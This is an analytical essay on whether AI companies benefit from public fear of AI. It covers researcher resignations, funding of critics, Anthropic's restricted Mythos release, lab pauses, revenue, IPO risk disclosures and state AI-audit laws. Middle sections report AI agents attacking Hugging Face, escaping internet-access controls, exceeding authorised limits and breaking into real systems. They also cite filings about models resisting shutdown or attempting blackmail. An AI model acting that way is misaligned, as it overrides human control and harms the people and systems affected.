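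The timing makes this stronger evidence than an ordinary resignation. Coxon could have waited two months, collected his shares and issued the same warning. Mills notes that other researchers who resigned over safety had left after years of work, presumably with their shares vested. Someone warning the public only to raise Anthropic's share price would have had a strong reason to stay.

Coxon still holds shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, and could gain if alarm raises the value of every leading lab. But he accused both OpenAI and Anthropic of gambling with people's lives, which seems unlikely to promote either. He may also have gained attention from his post, which had more than 115 million views, and perhaps a future career in AI safety. These rewards were uncertain when he resigned, but he was certain to lose his other shares.

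Coxon's sacrifice, like any other, is evidence only of what he believes. He had been at Anthropic for only four months, and he told Mills that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors. His concern was a prediction that pressure to race would make labs cut corners later.

Coxon also made a claim that is easier to check, that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). This admission embarrassed Hubinger's employer, though the work he leads also seems more important if the danger is real. Two researchers can't speak for thousands of employees, so an anonymous survey of all the labs' technical staff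 would be much better evidence of what most of them believe.

Employees who speak publicly may not be representative either. The most worried people are the most likely to resign, and those who stay may not voice their worries. Zvi Mowshowitz writes that current employees are discouraged from discussing their views on human extinction, mostly by cultural pressure but sometimes because they lack permission, especially at Anthropic. He argues that a company using fear as marketing wouldn't silence its own staff. His argument counts against a crude marketing campaign, but a company using fear as marketing might still want executives to deliver its warnings in carefully chosen words.

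### Who funds the critics?

Effort's article about Irregular traces money through several foundations and nonprofits, but its main text doesn't disclose who funds Effort. Blaze Media's friendly interview, *This startup is automating investigative journalism. Is that a good thing?*, doesn't mention Effort's investors or donors either. It describes how the staff of Brian Chau, Effort's founder and chief executive, use AI to search financial records, in one case those of all 249 donors to a Swiss foundation, and finish most articles in one to four days. Chau's business relies heavily on AI models, so he has a modest interest in keeping them cheap and lightly regulated.

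The Carousel's *Hey Federal Government, Maybe Look Into These Insane Stories*, which is full of praise for Chau, lists Effort among "openly RW [right-wing] media organizations." Political sympathies aren't a funding source, but Effort holds Tarbell's grantees responsible for the money behind them, so it should publish a list of its own backers, even if it has nothing embarrassing to disclose. Its website has a section for null results, which is good practice if Effort uses it to report leads that came to nothing.

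The Dossier asks readers for paid subscriptions and presents itself as free from pressure by institutional donors. Subscriptions avoid dependence on one rich funder, but they give a writer a reason to please paying readers. Fear of AI safety groups can presumably help sell subscriptions, just as fear of AI may help sell AI models. The Dossier's post celebrating the success of its investigation into AI safety groups ended with a request for subscriptions. Sacks had shared the investigation in a post with more than 21 million views, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, had amplified it.

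Interested outlets can still be right. The Dossier reported that staff from the Center for AI Safety, which has received money from Coefficient Giving, founded Humans First, a group aimed at conservatives. It said NBC had confirmed this. The Dossier attributed NBC's sympathetic tone partly to the reporter's Tarbell salary, but gave no evidence that a reporter without that funding would have written the story differently.

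These outlets also promote and rely on each other. The Dossier's *Using AI To Break Stories, And The Doomsday Cult Haunting Big Tech* is a podcast interview with Chau that promotes Effort. Freedom Bunker's complaint about Tarbell relied on Kevin Bass to trace the funding. Their agreement therefore adds little independent evidence.

In at least one case, the AI industry's side used AI-generated "journalists" to attack its critics. Obsolete, a newsletter whose author is promoting a book about AI, recounts how Tyler Johnston of the watchdog group the Midas Project caught the nonprofit Build American AI paying a contractor that used them. Leading the Future, the nonprofit's sister super PAC, replied that an outside vendor had used the platform without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. If that is true, the organisation knew very little about work done on its behalf. Because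 the reporters were invented, readers had no employment history to check.

### What a reader should look for

The disclosures below would help a reader judge a lab's risk report, a funded news story or an exposé of a safety group. Few documents contain them all. A missing disclosure is a reason to ask questions, not to assume the findings are false.

| Disclosure | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| Who paid, how much, and what share of the author's income that was | A list of names doesn't show which funder the author could least afford to lose |
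| Shares in AI companies held by the author, the funder and the funder's main donors | Transformer's promise covers its funders but not the companies they have a stake in |
| Who chose the author or tester | A firewall around individual stories doesn't cover hiring |
| Past jobs, job offers and close friendships at the organisations concerned | METR discloses its staff's social ties to labs, while Transformer's rules leave out friendships |
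| Who could block, delay or cut the text, and whether any cuts mattered | Readers can't otherwise tell a clean report from a censored one |
| The model version, safeguards, time and number of attempts | The same model can have a 5% or a 92% chance of success |
| Relevant tests, interviews or records that the author left out | A favourable result means less if several unfavourable ones are missing |
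| What finding would have changed the conclusion, written down beforehand | Authors can't then move the threshold after seeing the result |

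## Does public alarm bring AI companies more business?

Critics who say that labs profit from frightening people usually mean that fear increases sales of their models. Even a true, sincere warning can do that, so this claim is harder to dismiss than the accusation that labs invent the danger.

### How a warning could work as an advertisement

A company that says its model is too good at hacking to release is also telling customers that the model is very good with software. If the company then admits only a few chosen clients, access becomes a privilege and everyone else has a reason to seek it. Businesses that come to fear attackers using AI also need defences, which the same company can sell them.

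Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, made an early version of this argument in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Belshaw's *Criti-hype, a term I find both absurd and ugly-cute, like a pug* credits him with the word *criti-hype*, for criticism that feeds on hype and spreads it. The writer Cory Doctorow complains that Mark Zuckerberg sells investors on what amounts to a mind-control ray; critics who warn the public about the ray help to sell it. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, an interview with Vinsel, extended the idea to AI.

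Vinsel was mostly complaining about outsiders who believed a sales pitch and then panicked about it. In the 2026 version of the complaint, AI companies write the frightening pitch themselves. Sam Altman of OpenAI accused Anthropic of this in April, after it restricted access to a new model called Claude Mythos Preview. Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026) reports that he called the restriction "clearly incredible marketing" and compared Anthropic to someone who builds a bomb and then offers to sell you a shelter for $100 million. Altman runs Anthropic's main competitor, and he made the remark while promising that OpenAI would lean towards broader releases.

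The advertising argument fits some warnings much better than others. A lab that says its model can find flaws in any web browser when told to is boasting about a capability. But a bank choosing software to handle its accounts won't pay extra for a model whose maker says it might ignore instructions, because that is a defect. Anthropic issues both kinds of warning, and its critics rarely distinguish between them.

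The second kind could still help a company that seems more careful than its rivals, because customers who think carelessness is dangerous have more reason to value a careful supplier. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, an Associated Press report, says that AI's enormous risk and potential together are in some ways Anthropic's main selling point, and that the company courts business customers by stressing safety.

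### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic said in April 2026 that it would not make Mythos Preview generally available. According to the company, the model had found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in software, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic gave selected organisations access so that they could fix their systems before criminals obtained similar tools. Coinlive names Amazon, Apple and Microsoft among the selected organisations.

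Anthropic offered the participants up to $100 million worth of free use, rather than charging them from the start as Altman's joke implied. It planned to charge them afterwards at about five times the price of its best public model. Free samples are a standard way to win customers, and these went to some of the biggest software buyers in the world.

UK AISI's tests supported part of what Anthropic had said. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps of the institute's simulated attack on a corporate network, though it did so in only three of ten attempts. Nobody was defending the simulated network, so the institute couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a well-protected company. The tests also didn't address Anthropic's claim about thousands of unknown flaws, which outsiders can check only as software makers fix and disclose them.

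Altman was probably right that the release was good marketing. His suggestion that Anthropic had overstated the risk is less well supported, since a public body with no financial stake in Anthropic also found the model unusually capable. The tests can't show why Anthropic restricted the model, because a company that cared only about sales might also have restricted a dangerous model.

The revenue that Anthropic gave up would be better evidence about its motive. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the company's revenue in a recent quarter, so keeping the newest one from most customers was probably expensive. But Anthropic may not have had enough chips to serve everyone. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the company spent $5.0 billion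 in its third quarter on short-term computing contracts, which cost significantly more than its long-term ones. If computing was already that scarce in April, Anthropic might have rationed a large model anyway. Its records of spare computing capacity that month would help settle this.

### What pauses and shelved models cost

Labs keep stopping work because of danger, which would be odd if danger were good for business. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks in August 2026 and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. In September, an agent in training got past the controls on its internet access. OpenAI then said it would pause all other training, and all work with tools, for its most capable models.

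By the end of that month OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, according to The Wall Street Journal. The company had planned to release the model in October, but in internal tests it did not reliably stay within its authorised limits. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out on 17 November, so customers waited 17 to 47 days longer for a new model than planned. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale in the meantime.

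Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reports that President Trump told federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology, after the company refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic has told investors that its dispute with the Pentagon could lead customers to delay or cancel purchases.

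| Cost | Did the company choose it? | What it lost | Did it also serve the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's August pause | Yes, after an attack by its own agents | Two weeks of some training; a longer delay to its largest run | Yes, another attack would have been worse |
| OpenAI's September pause | Yes, after another breach | Work on its most capable models, for as long as it lasted | Yes, for the same reason |
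| Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra | Yes | A few weeks of sales of a new model | Yes, it avoided selling an unreliable product |
| Anthropic's halted tests and training | Yes, after its models broke into real systems | Several weeks of some work | Yes, it limited further break-ins |
| Anthropic's Pentagon dispute | It chose to refuse, but not the penalty | Federal business and perhaps some private customers | Possibly, with customers who share its objections |
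| Lawsuits over catastrophic risk | No | Legal fees and possible damages | No |
| Public hostility | No | Security costs, local opposition to data centres | No |

The pauses are good evidence that both companies took these particular failures seriously. They are weaker evidence about whether alarm is a sales strategy, because most manufacturers stop production after an accident, even at a loss, whatever they believe about their products in general. OpenAI had little to gain by selling a model that didn't stay within its limits, whether or not it believed AI could cause human extinction.

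Pauses are also a drawback of building dangerous models, whereas the marketing claim is about the effect of talking about them. Lawsuits are more relevant to that claim. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) reports that a coalition of advocacy groups is suing Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. Each public warning by an executive makes it easier to prove that the company knew of the danger. A company that cared only about profit would have to weigh that legal risk against any extra sales, particularly since Anthropic has told investors that the whole insurance industry might not have the capacity to cover a catastrophe.

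Hostility toward AI companies is harder to attribute to their executives' warnings about extinction. Someone attacked Altman's house in April 2026, and a Fortune headline described a generational divide in online reactions. People also resent the companies' effects on jobs, electricity and water, which would exist even without the warnings.

### Why Anthropic's revenue doesn't settle it

Anthropic's sales grew enormously in 2026, while it was warning the public about its own products. The table shows the quarterly figures beside the main alarms. The figures for the second quarter and the latest quarter come from the accounts that Rijo describes, and the first-quarter figure is the half-year total minus the second quarter's. The figure for late 2025 is roughly the full year's revenue minus that of the first nine months.

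| Quarter | Revenue | Growth on the previous quarter | Main alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–December 2025 | about $2.1 billion | about 50% | None on the scale of the later ones |
| January–March 2026 | $4.7 billion | about 125% | The Pentagon dispute |
| April–June 2026 | $11.6 billion | 144% | Mythos Preview |
| July–September 2026 | $17.0 billion | 47% | Break-ins by several labs' models; Coxon's resignation; Amodei's essay on slowing down |

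Revenue more than doubled in the second quarter, but that doesn't show that the Mythos warnings increased sales, because revenue had also more than doubled in the quarter before. Growth then slowed sharply in the summer, when public alarm was at its peak. The slowdown is no better evidence that alarm repels customers.

Anthropic's products and prices changed too. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Zvi blames the slower summer on models that users disliked, a data retention problem and strong competition from OpenAI, and mentions claims that demand is seasonal. Yeni Şafak reports that OpenAI cut its prices fivefold in July and that Anthropic cut its Opus prices by 20% in September. Any of these could have affected revenue more than a magazine interview about extinction did.

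The hardest problem is that more capable models can increase both alarm and revenue. They attract more customers and give people more to worry about, so the two would rise together even if no customer had ever heard a warning. Revenue growth can also cause alarm, because a company with more money can train the next, more worrying model sooner.

### A randomised survey

A survey could separate the effect of a warning from the effect of the model's ability. Researchers would recruit people who buy software for companies and assign each of them at random to one of four descriptions of the same invented model:

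1. What the model does and what it costs.
2. The same, plus test scores that show great skill at hacking.
3. The scores, plus a warning from the maker that the model is dangerous.
4. The scores and the warning, plus a statement that only selected customers may buy it.

The buyers would then choose between this model and a rival's, and state the most they would pay. Comparing the second and third groups' answers would show the effect of alarm, and comparing the third and fourth groups' would show the effect of scarcity. Without the second group, researchers would mistake the appeal of a powerful model for that of a frightening one.

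Suppose 30% of the second group choose the model and the warning raises that to 35%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need almost 1,400 people in each group, or about 5,500 in all. According to Rijo, Anthropic has just over 11,900 customers worth at least $100,000 a year, so recruiting enough buyers of that size would be hard. Detecting an effect twice as large would take about 1,400 people in all. The same design would work on investors, who could read a summary of a share offering with or without the passages on extinction and say what they would pay for a share.

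People don't always buy what they say they would buy. A lab could get a better answer by randomly varying the wording of its real sales emails and counting the orders each version brings in. Companies routinely run tests like this, so some labs may already know whether warnings increase sales, and the results could be among the marketing materials the FTC has demanded.

### An event study

Economists use *event studies* to measure how a piece of news changed the value of a company. They first estimate how the company's shares usually move with the market, from several months of ordinary trading. The *abnormal return* on the day of the news is the actual return minus the return that this relationship predicts:

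abnormal return = *R* − (*a* + *b* × *M*)

Here *R* is the return on the company's shares, *M* is the return on the market, *b* is how strongly the shares usually respond to the market, and *a* is their usual return on a day when the market doesn't move.

In this invented example, the head of a publicly traded lab warns that its new model could cripple power grids, and the market falls by 1% the same day.

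| Company | *a* | *b* | Predicted return | Actual return | Abnormal return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lab that gave the warning | 0.05% | 1.5 | −1.45% | +0.55% | +2.0% |
| A rival lab that said nothing | 0.05% | 1.2 | −1.15% | +0.35% | +1.5% |
| A company that sells security software | 0% | 1.0 | −1.0% | +2.0% | +3.0% |

The lab's shares rose by about half a percent, which was 2% better than predicted. For a company worth $2 trillion, that difference is $40 billion. But the rival gained almost as much without issuing a warning, so at most half a percentage point seems specific to the lab that issued one. The security company's gain fits the idea that fear leads people to buy defences, though in this case the money goes to a company other than the lab that gave the warning.

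A 2% gain on the day of a single warning is weak evidence. If the lab's abnormal returns typically vary by 2.5 percentage points from day to day, that gain is well within ordinary noise. An average gain of 2% over 25 separate warnings would be far more convincing, because the uncertainty in the average falls to 2.5 / √25, or half a percentage point.

Labs often issue warnings on the day they launch a model, so if their share price rises, investors may be responding to the model rather than the warning. A study should therefore concentrate on warnings that came without a product. Coxon's resignation in September would have been an ideal case, but Anthropic had no share price then. Amazon and Google own parts of Anthropic and were listed, but if Anthropic made up 5% of Amazon's value, a 2% rise in Anthropic's value would move Amazon's shares by only 0.1%. Zvi infers from prediction markets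 that the summer's revenue figures lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. Researchers could use those markets to study earlier events, if enough people were trading in them.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November and closed that day at just over $97, 17% above the offer price, while American indexes hit seven-month lows (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). That gain isn't an abnormal return in the sense above, because a new share has no trading history from which to predict its return, and shares often jump on their first day. There was also too little history when Amodei published his second essay on pacing, after only about two weeks of trading. A proper study of Anthropic's own shares will have to wait until well into 2027, or use an estimate of *b* from similar companies.

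### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October 2026. OpenAI filed a draft confidentially in June, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*, and Yeni Şafak reports that the company plans to delay its listing until 2027. For now, Anthropic's prospectus is the one available to compare with a lab's public warnings.

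US law lets investors sue over a registration statement that contains a materially false claim or leaves out something important. The State of AI, a little-known site, argued before the filing that Anthropic had unusually little to lose by discussing existential risk, because doing so distinguished its products and nobody had to sign a securities filing about it. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) considered how the lawyers would phrase such a risk and attempted a version.

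| Subject | What Anthropic's people said in public | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10–25%; Evan Hubinger puts it above 10% within the decade | Without enough safeguards, advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" |
| Loss of control | Amodei said in September that within 6 to 12 months AI could lead a swarm of agents able to take over the internet | Models might resist being shut down, attempt blackmail, or do harm at scale without human involvement |
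| AI that improves AI | Amodei asked the industry to slow down so that safety research could catch up | Progress could outrun Anthropic's ability to evaluate and safeguard new models |
| The price of caution | Amodei promised on the day of the listing to take as long as necessary over safety | Safety measures could slow Anthropic's progress compared with less cautious rivals |

Anthropic kept its warnings in its IPO filing, where it is liable for what it writes. This is only weak evidence that the warnings were more than publicity, because shareholders who lose money sue over dangers that a company hid and have little reason to sue over dangers that it exaggerated. Lawyers therefore list every risk they can think of. Jay Ritter, who studies share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that sprawling lists of risks are common (*Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*).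 Anthropic's list is still long, at 93 of 335 pages, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX.

The tone of the filing is more informative. Zvi noted that it mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and thought Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety. Nolan called the risk disclosures perhaps the wildest ever from a company going public. Both can be right, since the filing is alarming compared with other prospectuses but rather mild compared with Amodei's interviews. If Anthropic and its bankers had believed that fear attracts investors, they probably wouldn't have toned down the warnings in the document meant to sell the shares. Fear might still attract customers, who are buying a tool and, unlike investors, wouldn't share the company's liability.

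Anthropic also told investors, by Zvi's reading, that it will lose business to rivals unless it uses AI to build better AI. On 2 November it added that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress caused by AI. Those statements are hard to reconcile with a call for the industry to slow down. Zvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless other companies do. Amodei didn't set that condition on the day of the listing, when he promised that Anthropic would "pace the training and deployment of AI systems" and would not bend to business pressure, as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*.

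That promise cost nothing when he made it, a day after the shares were priced. Keeping it could become expensive, but ordinary shareholders couldn't easily stop him, because Anthropic's founders jointly control 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share.

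## Do AI safety laws favour the companies that support them?

Anthropic has supported several laws that regulate Anthropic or its auditors. Critics take this as a sign that the laws suit the company, while its defenders take it as a sign of good faith. The laws themselves are useful evidence because they specify who must comply and what they must do.

### Bootleggers, Baptists and barriers to entry

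George Stigler's *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) argues that regulation serves industry. Established companies may want subsidies or fixed prices, but above all they may want the state to keep new rivals out. They usually succeed because each has more at stake than any member of the public. Suppose a rule costs ten million customers a dollar a year each and brings ten companies a million dollars each. The companies will hire lobbyists to support it, but hardly any customers will object. Stigler's examples included railroads that wanted low weight limits for trucks, and occupations that used state licences to restrict competition.

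Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how such rules can win public support. Baptists in the American South wanted laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought Sunday sales were wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, benefited from the same laws because their legal competitors had to close that day. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to vote for the laws, which the bootleggers could not have done. The two groups didn't need to meet, and the Baptists could be sincere.

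Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who invests in AI startups, applied Yandle's idea to AI in a 2023 essay, *Why AI Will Save the World*. He cast people who sincerely fear AI as the Baptists and chief executives who would profit from barriers to competition as the bootleggers, though the same person could be both. Opponents of AI laws can form a similar alliance, in which people who care about startups give large companies that don't want rules a respectable argument.

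Yandle's theory doesn't imply that a law is bad. Sunday closing might reduce drunkenness and also enrich bootleggers.

### Sacks's charge and Anthropic's reply

David Sacks made his best-known accusation in October 2025, after Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published an essay about his fear of what AI might become. Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory capture strategy and said it was principally responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that was damaging startups. His accusation is close to Stigler's theory, with fear as the means of getting the rules.

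Dario Amodei replied a week later that California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them used Anthropic's models. The second argument covers startups that build products on Claude, since Anthropic profits from them, but not startups that compete with Anthropic by training their own frontier models.

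State politicians explain the "frenzy" differently. WTTW News' *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026) quotes the governor of Illinois saying that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote California's SB 813, gave much the same reason in his office's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*. Politicians have their own reasons to say this, but Sacks would need evidence that these laws would have failed, or looked different, without Anthropic.

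### What the five laws require

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) compares the three states' laws on frontier developers. The table also includes two California laws about auditors.

| Law | Who must comply | Main requirements | Recorded positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, signed September 2025 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | A public safety framework; a report with each new model; incident reports within 15 days | For: Anthropic. Critical: OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz, trade groups |
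| New York's RAISE Act, signed December 2025 | The same two thresholds | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours | For, once signed: Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Illinois SB 315, signed July 2026 | The same two thresholds | Similar duties; incident reports within 72 hours; a yearly independent audit from 2028 | Against state AI laws generally: the Trump administration |
| California SB 813, signed September 2026 | No developer; only organisations that want a state designation as expert assessors | State criteria for those organisations by 2028 | For: Anthropic, Encode, Fathom. Against: Business Software Alliance |
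| California AB 1405, signed September 2026 | Anyone who audits an AI system's controls for compliance with California law | Registration and independence rules from 2029 | For: Anthropic, A-LIGN, Fathom, Omidyar Network. Against: Business Software Alliance, TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce |

Levi and colleagues add that New York's law also requires more than $100 million in computing costs.

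When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it said the bill would formalise what it and other leading labs already did. OpenAI didn't endorse the bill. In an August 2025 letter, it asked Governor Gavin Newsom to treat labs as compliant if they had joined a comparable European or federal scheme, and warned him against rules that would drive startups out of California. Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, publicly called the letter misleading. Andreessen Horowitz, the investment firm that Andreessen co-founded, argued that many state AI bills might be unconstitutional because they interfered with trade between states.

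Anthropic's record on New York's law doesn't fit Sacks's theory well. In June 2025, when the bill was broader, Clark said that Anthropic hadn't taken a position on it and worried that it might burden smaller companies. A company that wanted to burden them would have had little reason to raise that objection. One of the bill's sponsors replied to Clark that he had designed it not to apply to smaller companies.

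The two California laws of 2026 impose no requirements on Anthropic. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which states that the law doesn't require any developer to hire an assessor or undergo an audit. AB 1405 regulates auditors, and California hasn't yet required frontier labs to use one. Anthropic therefore gave up little by supporting these laws, so its support doesn't reveal much about its motives. But both laws could matter later. MLex (2026) describes them as a first step towards the infrastructure for future audit requirements.

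### Why the thresholds weaken the charge

The three laws on frontier developers place no duties on a startup that uses someone else's model or trains a small one of its own, so they are not a barrier to entry for such a startup.

A company that can pay for a training run of 10²⁶ operations can also afford legal advice on SB 53. Nvidia's H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40% of that in a real training run. At the lower rate, the training would take about 70 million chip-hours, or $140 million at $2 per chip-hour.

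Amodei slightly overstated the exemption, however, because a developer below the revenue threshold still has some duties if its model is above the computing threshold. Under the Senate-passed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, it must publish a short report on each new model, including its release date, languages and intended uses. It must also report serious incidents and avoid materially false statements about catastrophic risk. These duties are light, and a competent employee could write the report in a day or two. Only developers above the revenue threshold need a full safety framework and an auditor.

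The computing threshold will exclude fewer companies as chips improve. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* cites projections of about 30 models above it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030, compared with a handful today. When a developer modifies a model, the Illinois text also counts the computing used in the original training. A startup that adapts a very large open model might therefore count as a frontier developer, depending on how officials read the definition. The heavier duties would not apply to it until its revenue passed $500 million.

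The revenue threshold may even help newcomers. A lab that had raised billions of dollars but sold almost nothing could train a model as dangerous as Anthropic's without having to publish a safety framework. This is a safety loophole, and a company trying to keep such labs out would not want it.

### How the laws could still help the largest labs

Fixed costs take up the largest share of revenue at companies just above the threshold. If compliance cost $10 million a year, an invented figure, it would take 2% of revenue at a company with $500 million a year. Anthropic's revenue was $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and at that pace the same cost would take about 0.015%. The Illinois agency can also charge large developers fees to cover its costs, in shares that Levi and colleagues describe as pro rata. If every company paid the same fee, the smallest would pay the largest share of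 its revenue.

Fines also take a larger share of a smaller company's revenue. Illinois can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue works out at about $7.7 million an hour, so the larger fine would cost it 23 minutes of revenue. The same fine would cost a company with annual revenue of $500 million more than two days of revenue. Neither fine would ruin a company of either size, and a large lab might reasonably decide that breaking the law was cheaper than delaying a model.

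Anthropic might also hope to hurt other large labs. The economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed in 1983 that a company can profit from a rule that raises its own costs if the rule raises its rivals' costs by more. SB 53 mostly requires things that Anthropic already did, while a secretive rival such as xAI would have to change more. This version of the charge is more plausible than Sacks's because the laws do apply to large rivals. But the costs are small, and even $10 million a year would hardly affect competition in an industry where Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing in a single quarter.

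SB 813 could give large labs a subtler advantage because it has no revenue threshold. If someone sues a developer over harm caused by an AI system, the law treats an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence. A large lab can easily afford an audit to show a jury, but a small developer may not be able to. The Business Software Alliance represents large software companies, which would rather not have audits at all, but it made a good point when it warned that courts might come to expect voluntary audits.

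CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that the bill originally gave developers of certified models a defence against claims for injury or property damage. A later draft replaced this with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which a victim could try to rebut. Either version would have given large companies valuable legal protection. The final law contains neither, so legislators moved the text away from the industry's interests on this point.

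The largest labs could also influence the standards. SB 813 requires working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. The state agency may consult startups too, but a startup has fewer people to send to meetings. A lab could try to get its own procedures adopted as the standard, so that its rivals would have to adapt. The working groups' drafts will show whether any lab does this.

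### Who gains from compulsory audits

Of the three states with frontier AI laws, only Illinois makes large developers hire independent auditors, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Auditors are the obvious beneficiaries, because the law guarantees them customers.

The audit market will be small at first. If ten companies each paid auditors $2 million a year (both numbers are invented), the total would be $20 million. That is roughly what it costs to run a firm the size of Irregular, but it would be a tiny share of a big accounting firm's revenue.

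The organisations that test frontier models may not get most of this work. Under the Illinois law, an auditor checks whether a lab has followed its published framework and the law's other requirements, and examines the lab's internal controls, but doesn't have to test any models. The work would suit an accounting firm or a consultancy such as Accenture, which already works with Anthropic. The auditor must have experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier AI safety, so testers might work as subcontractors. METR takes no payment for assessments that name a company, so it would have to do the work for free or change its policy.

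When Anthropic supported SB 813, it distinguished auditors, who check a company's internal controls, from verification organisations, which can test the models themselves and "check the homework" of the developer. Testers such as METR and Apollo Research more closely resemble verification organisations, but no state law requires a lab to hire them for this work.

Some suppliers did support the California bills. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) lists A-LIGN, which sells compliance audits, among the supporters. The supporters of SB 813 include Eticas, which audits algorithms, and Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent verification of AI. In January, California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) named Fathom as the source of the bill, but by August the committee named the bill's author instead. METR, Apollo, Irregular and OpenAI don't appear on either list. The lists would miss private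 conversations and lobbying through trade groups, but they provide no evidence that METR is campaigning for testing requirements that would bring it business.

The three laws with audit rules handle conflicts of interest differently. The Illinois column uses the version the state Senate passed.

| Question | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the company under review pay? | Yes | Yes, at reasonable market rates | Yes, if the pay is reasonable |
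| Can payment depend on the findings? | No | No | The law has no explicit ban, but its general rule on independence probably prevents it |
| What about other financial ties? | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | The state must consider how the organisation manages them | The auditor may have none that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence |
| What about jobs? | The report must disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest | The state sets its own criteria | Audit staff may not discuss jobs with the company during the audit, or have worked there on the same subject in the past 12 months |
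| Who picks the auditor? | The company | The company | The company |

AB 1405 also stops auditors from reviewing their own work. For example, Apollo, which sells a product for monitoring AI systems, couldn't conduct a covered audit that required it to judge a monitoring system it had built for the same lab. The rule would matter a lot in this small field, where the people who know how to check a safeguard have often helped to build it.

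All three laws keep the client-pays model, which the Gujarat experiment suggests is a serious weakness. None requires random assignment, pooled fees or repeat checks by a second team.

Illinois gives its auditors strong rights to information. They must be able to see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of the lab's published documents. Wilson Sonsini's account of the enacted law also describes this right. The lab can insist that auditors read the material on its premises and take no copies. The lab then publishes the auditor's report with redactions, which it must explain as far as secrecy allows. An auditor would therefore find it hard to miss a serious failure by accident, but readers would still depend on the auditor's willingness to report one.

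The legislature weakened AB 1405 before passing it. A 2025 version barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are working on the audit. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2029.

The California Board of Accountancy, which licenses accountants, appears on CalMatters' list of opponents. An August 2026 amendment then let licensed accountants meet the independence rules by following their profession's own standards. The Board is missing from the list of opponents that Senate staff checked on 25 August. This fits Stigler's theory that industries obtain regulation that benefits them. But accountants already have detailed rules on independence, so a second set might have added paperwork without adding protection.

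The registration fee could do more to keep competitors out. California expects the auditor registry to cost between $5 million and $10 million a year, and the agency may set fees high enough to cover its reasonable costs. If 50 auditors registered and split the full cost equally, each would owe at least $100,000 a year. A large accounting firm could easily pay that, but a new firm with five employees might decide not to register. The state could avoid this by paying part of the cost or basing fees on revenue.

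### What researchers have found about capture

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts about regulatory capture in the United States for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024). They asked which outcomes would count as capture, which companies were influencing policy, and how. The experts mainly feared that companies would prevent regulation, weaken it, or get it to emphasise some goals over others. They were less worried about heavy rules shutting out startups, which is what Sacks fears.

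| Channel of influence | What it means | Interviews that mentioned it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems policymakers discuss | 15 of 17 |
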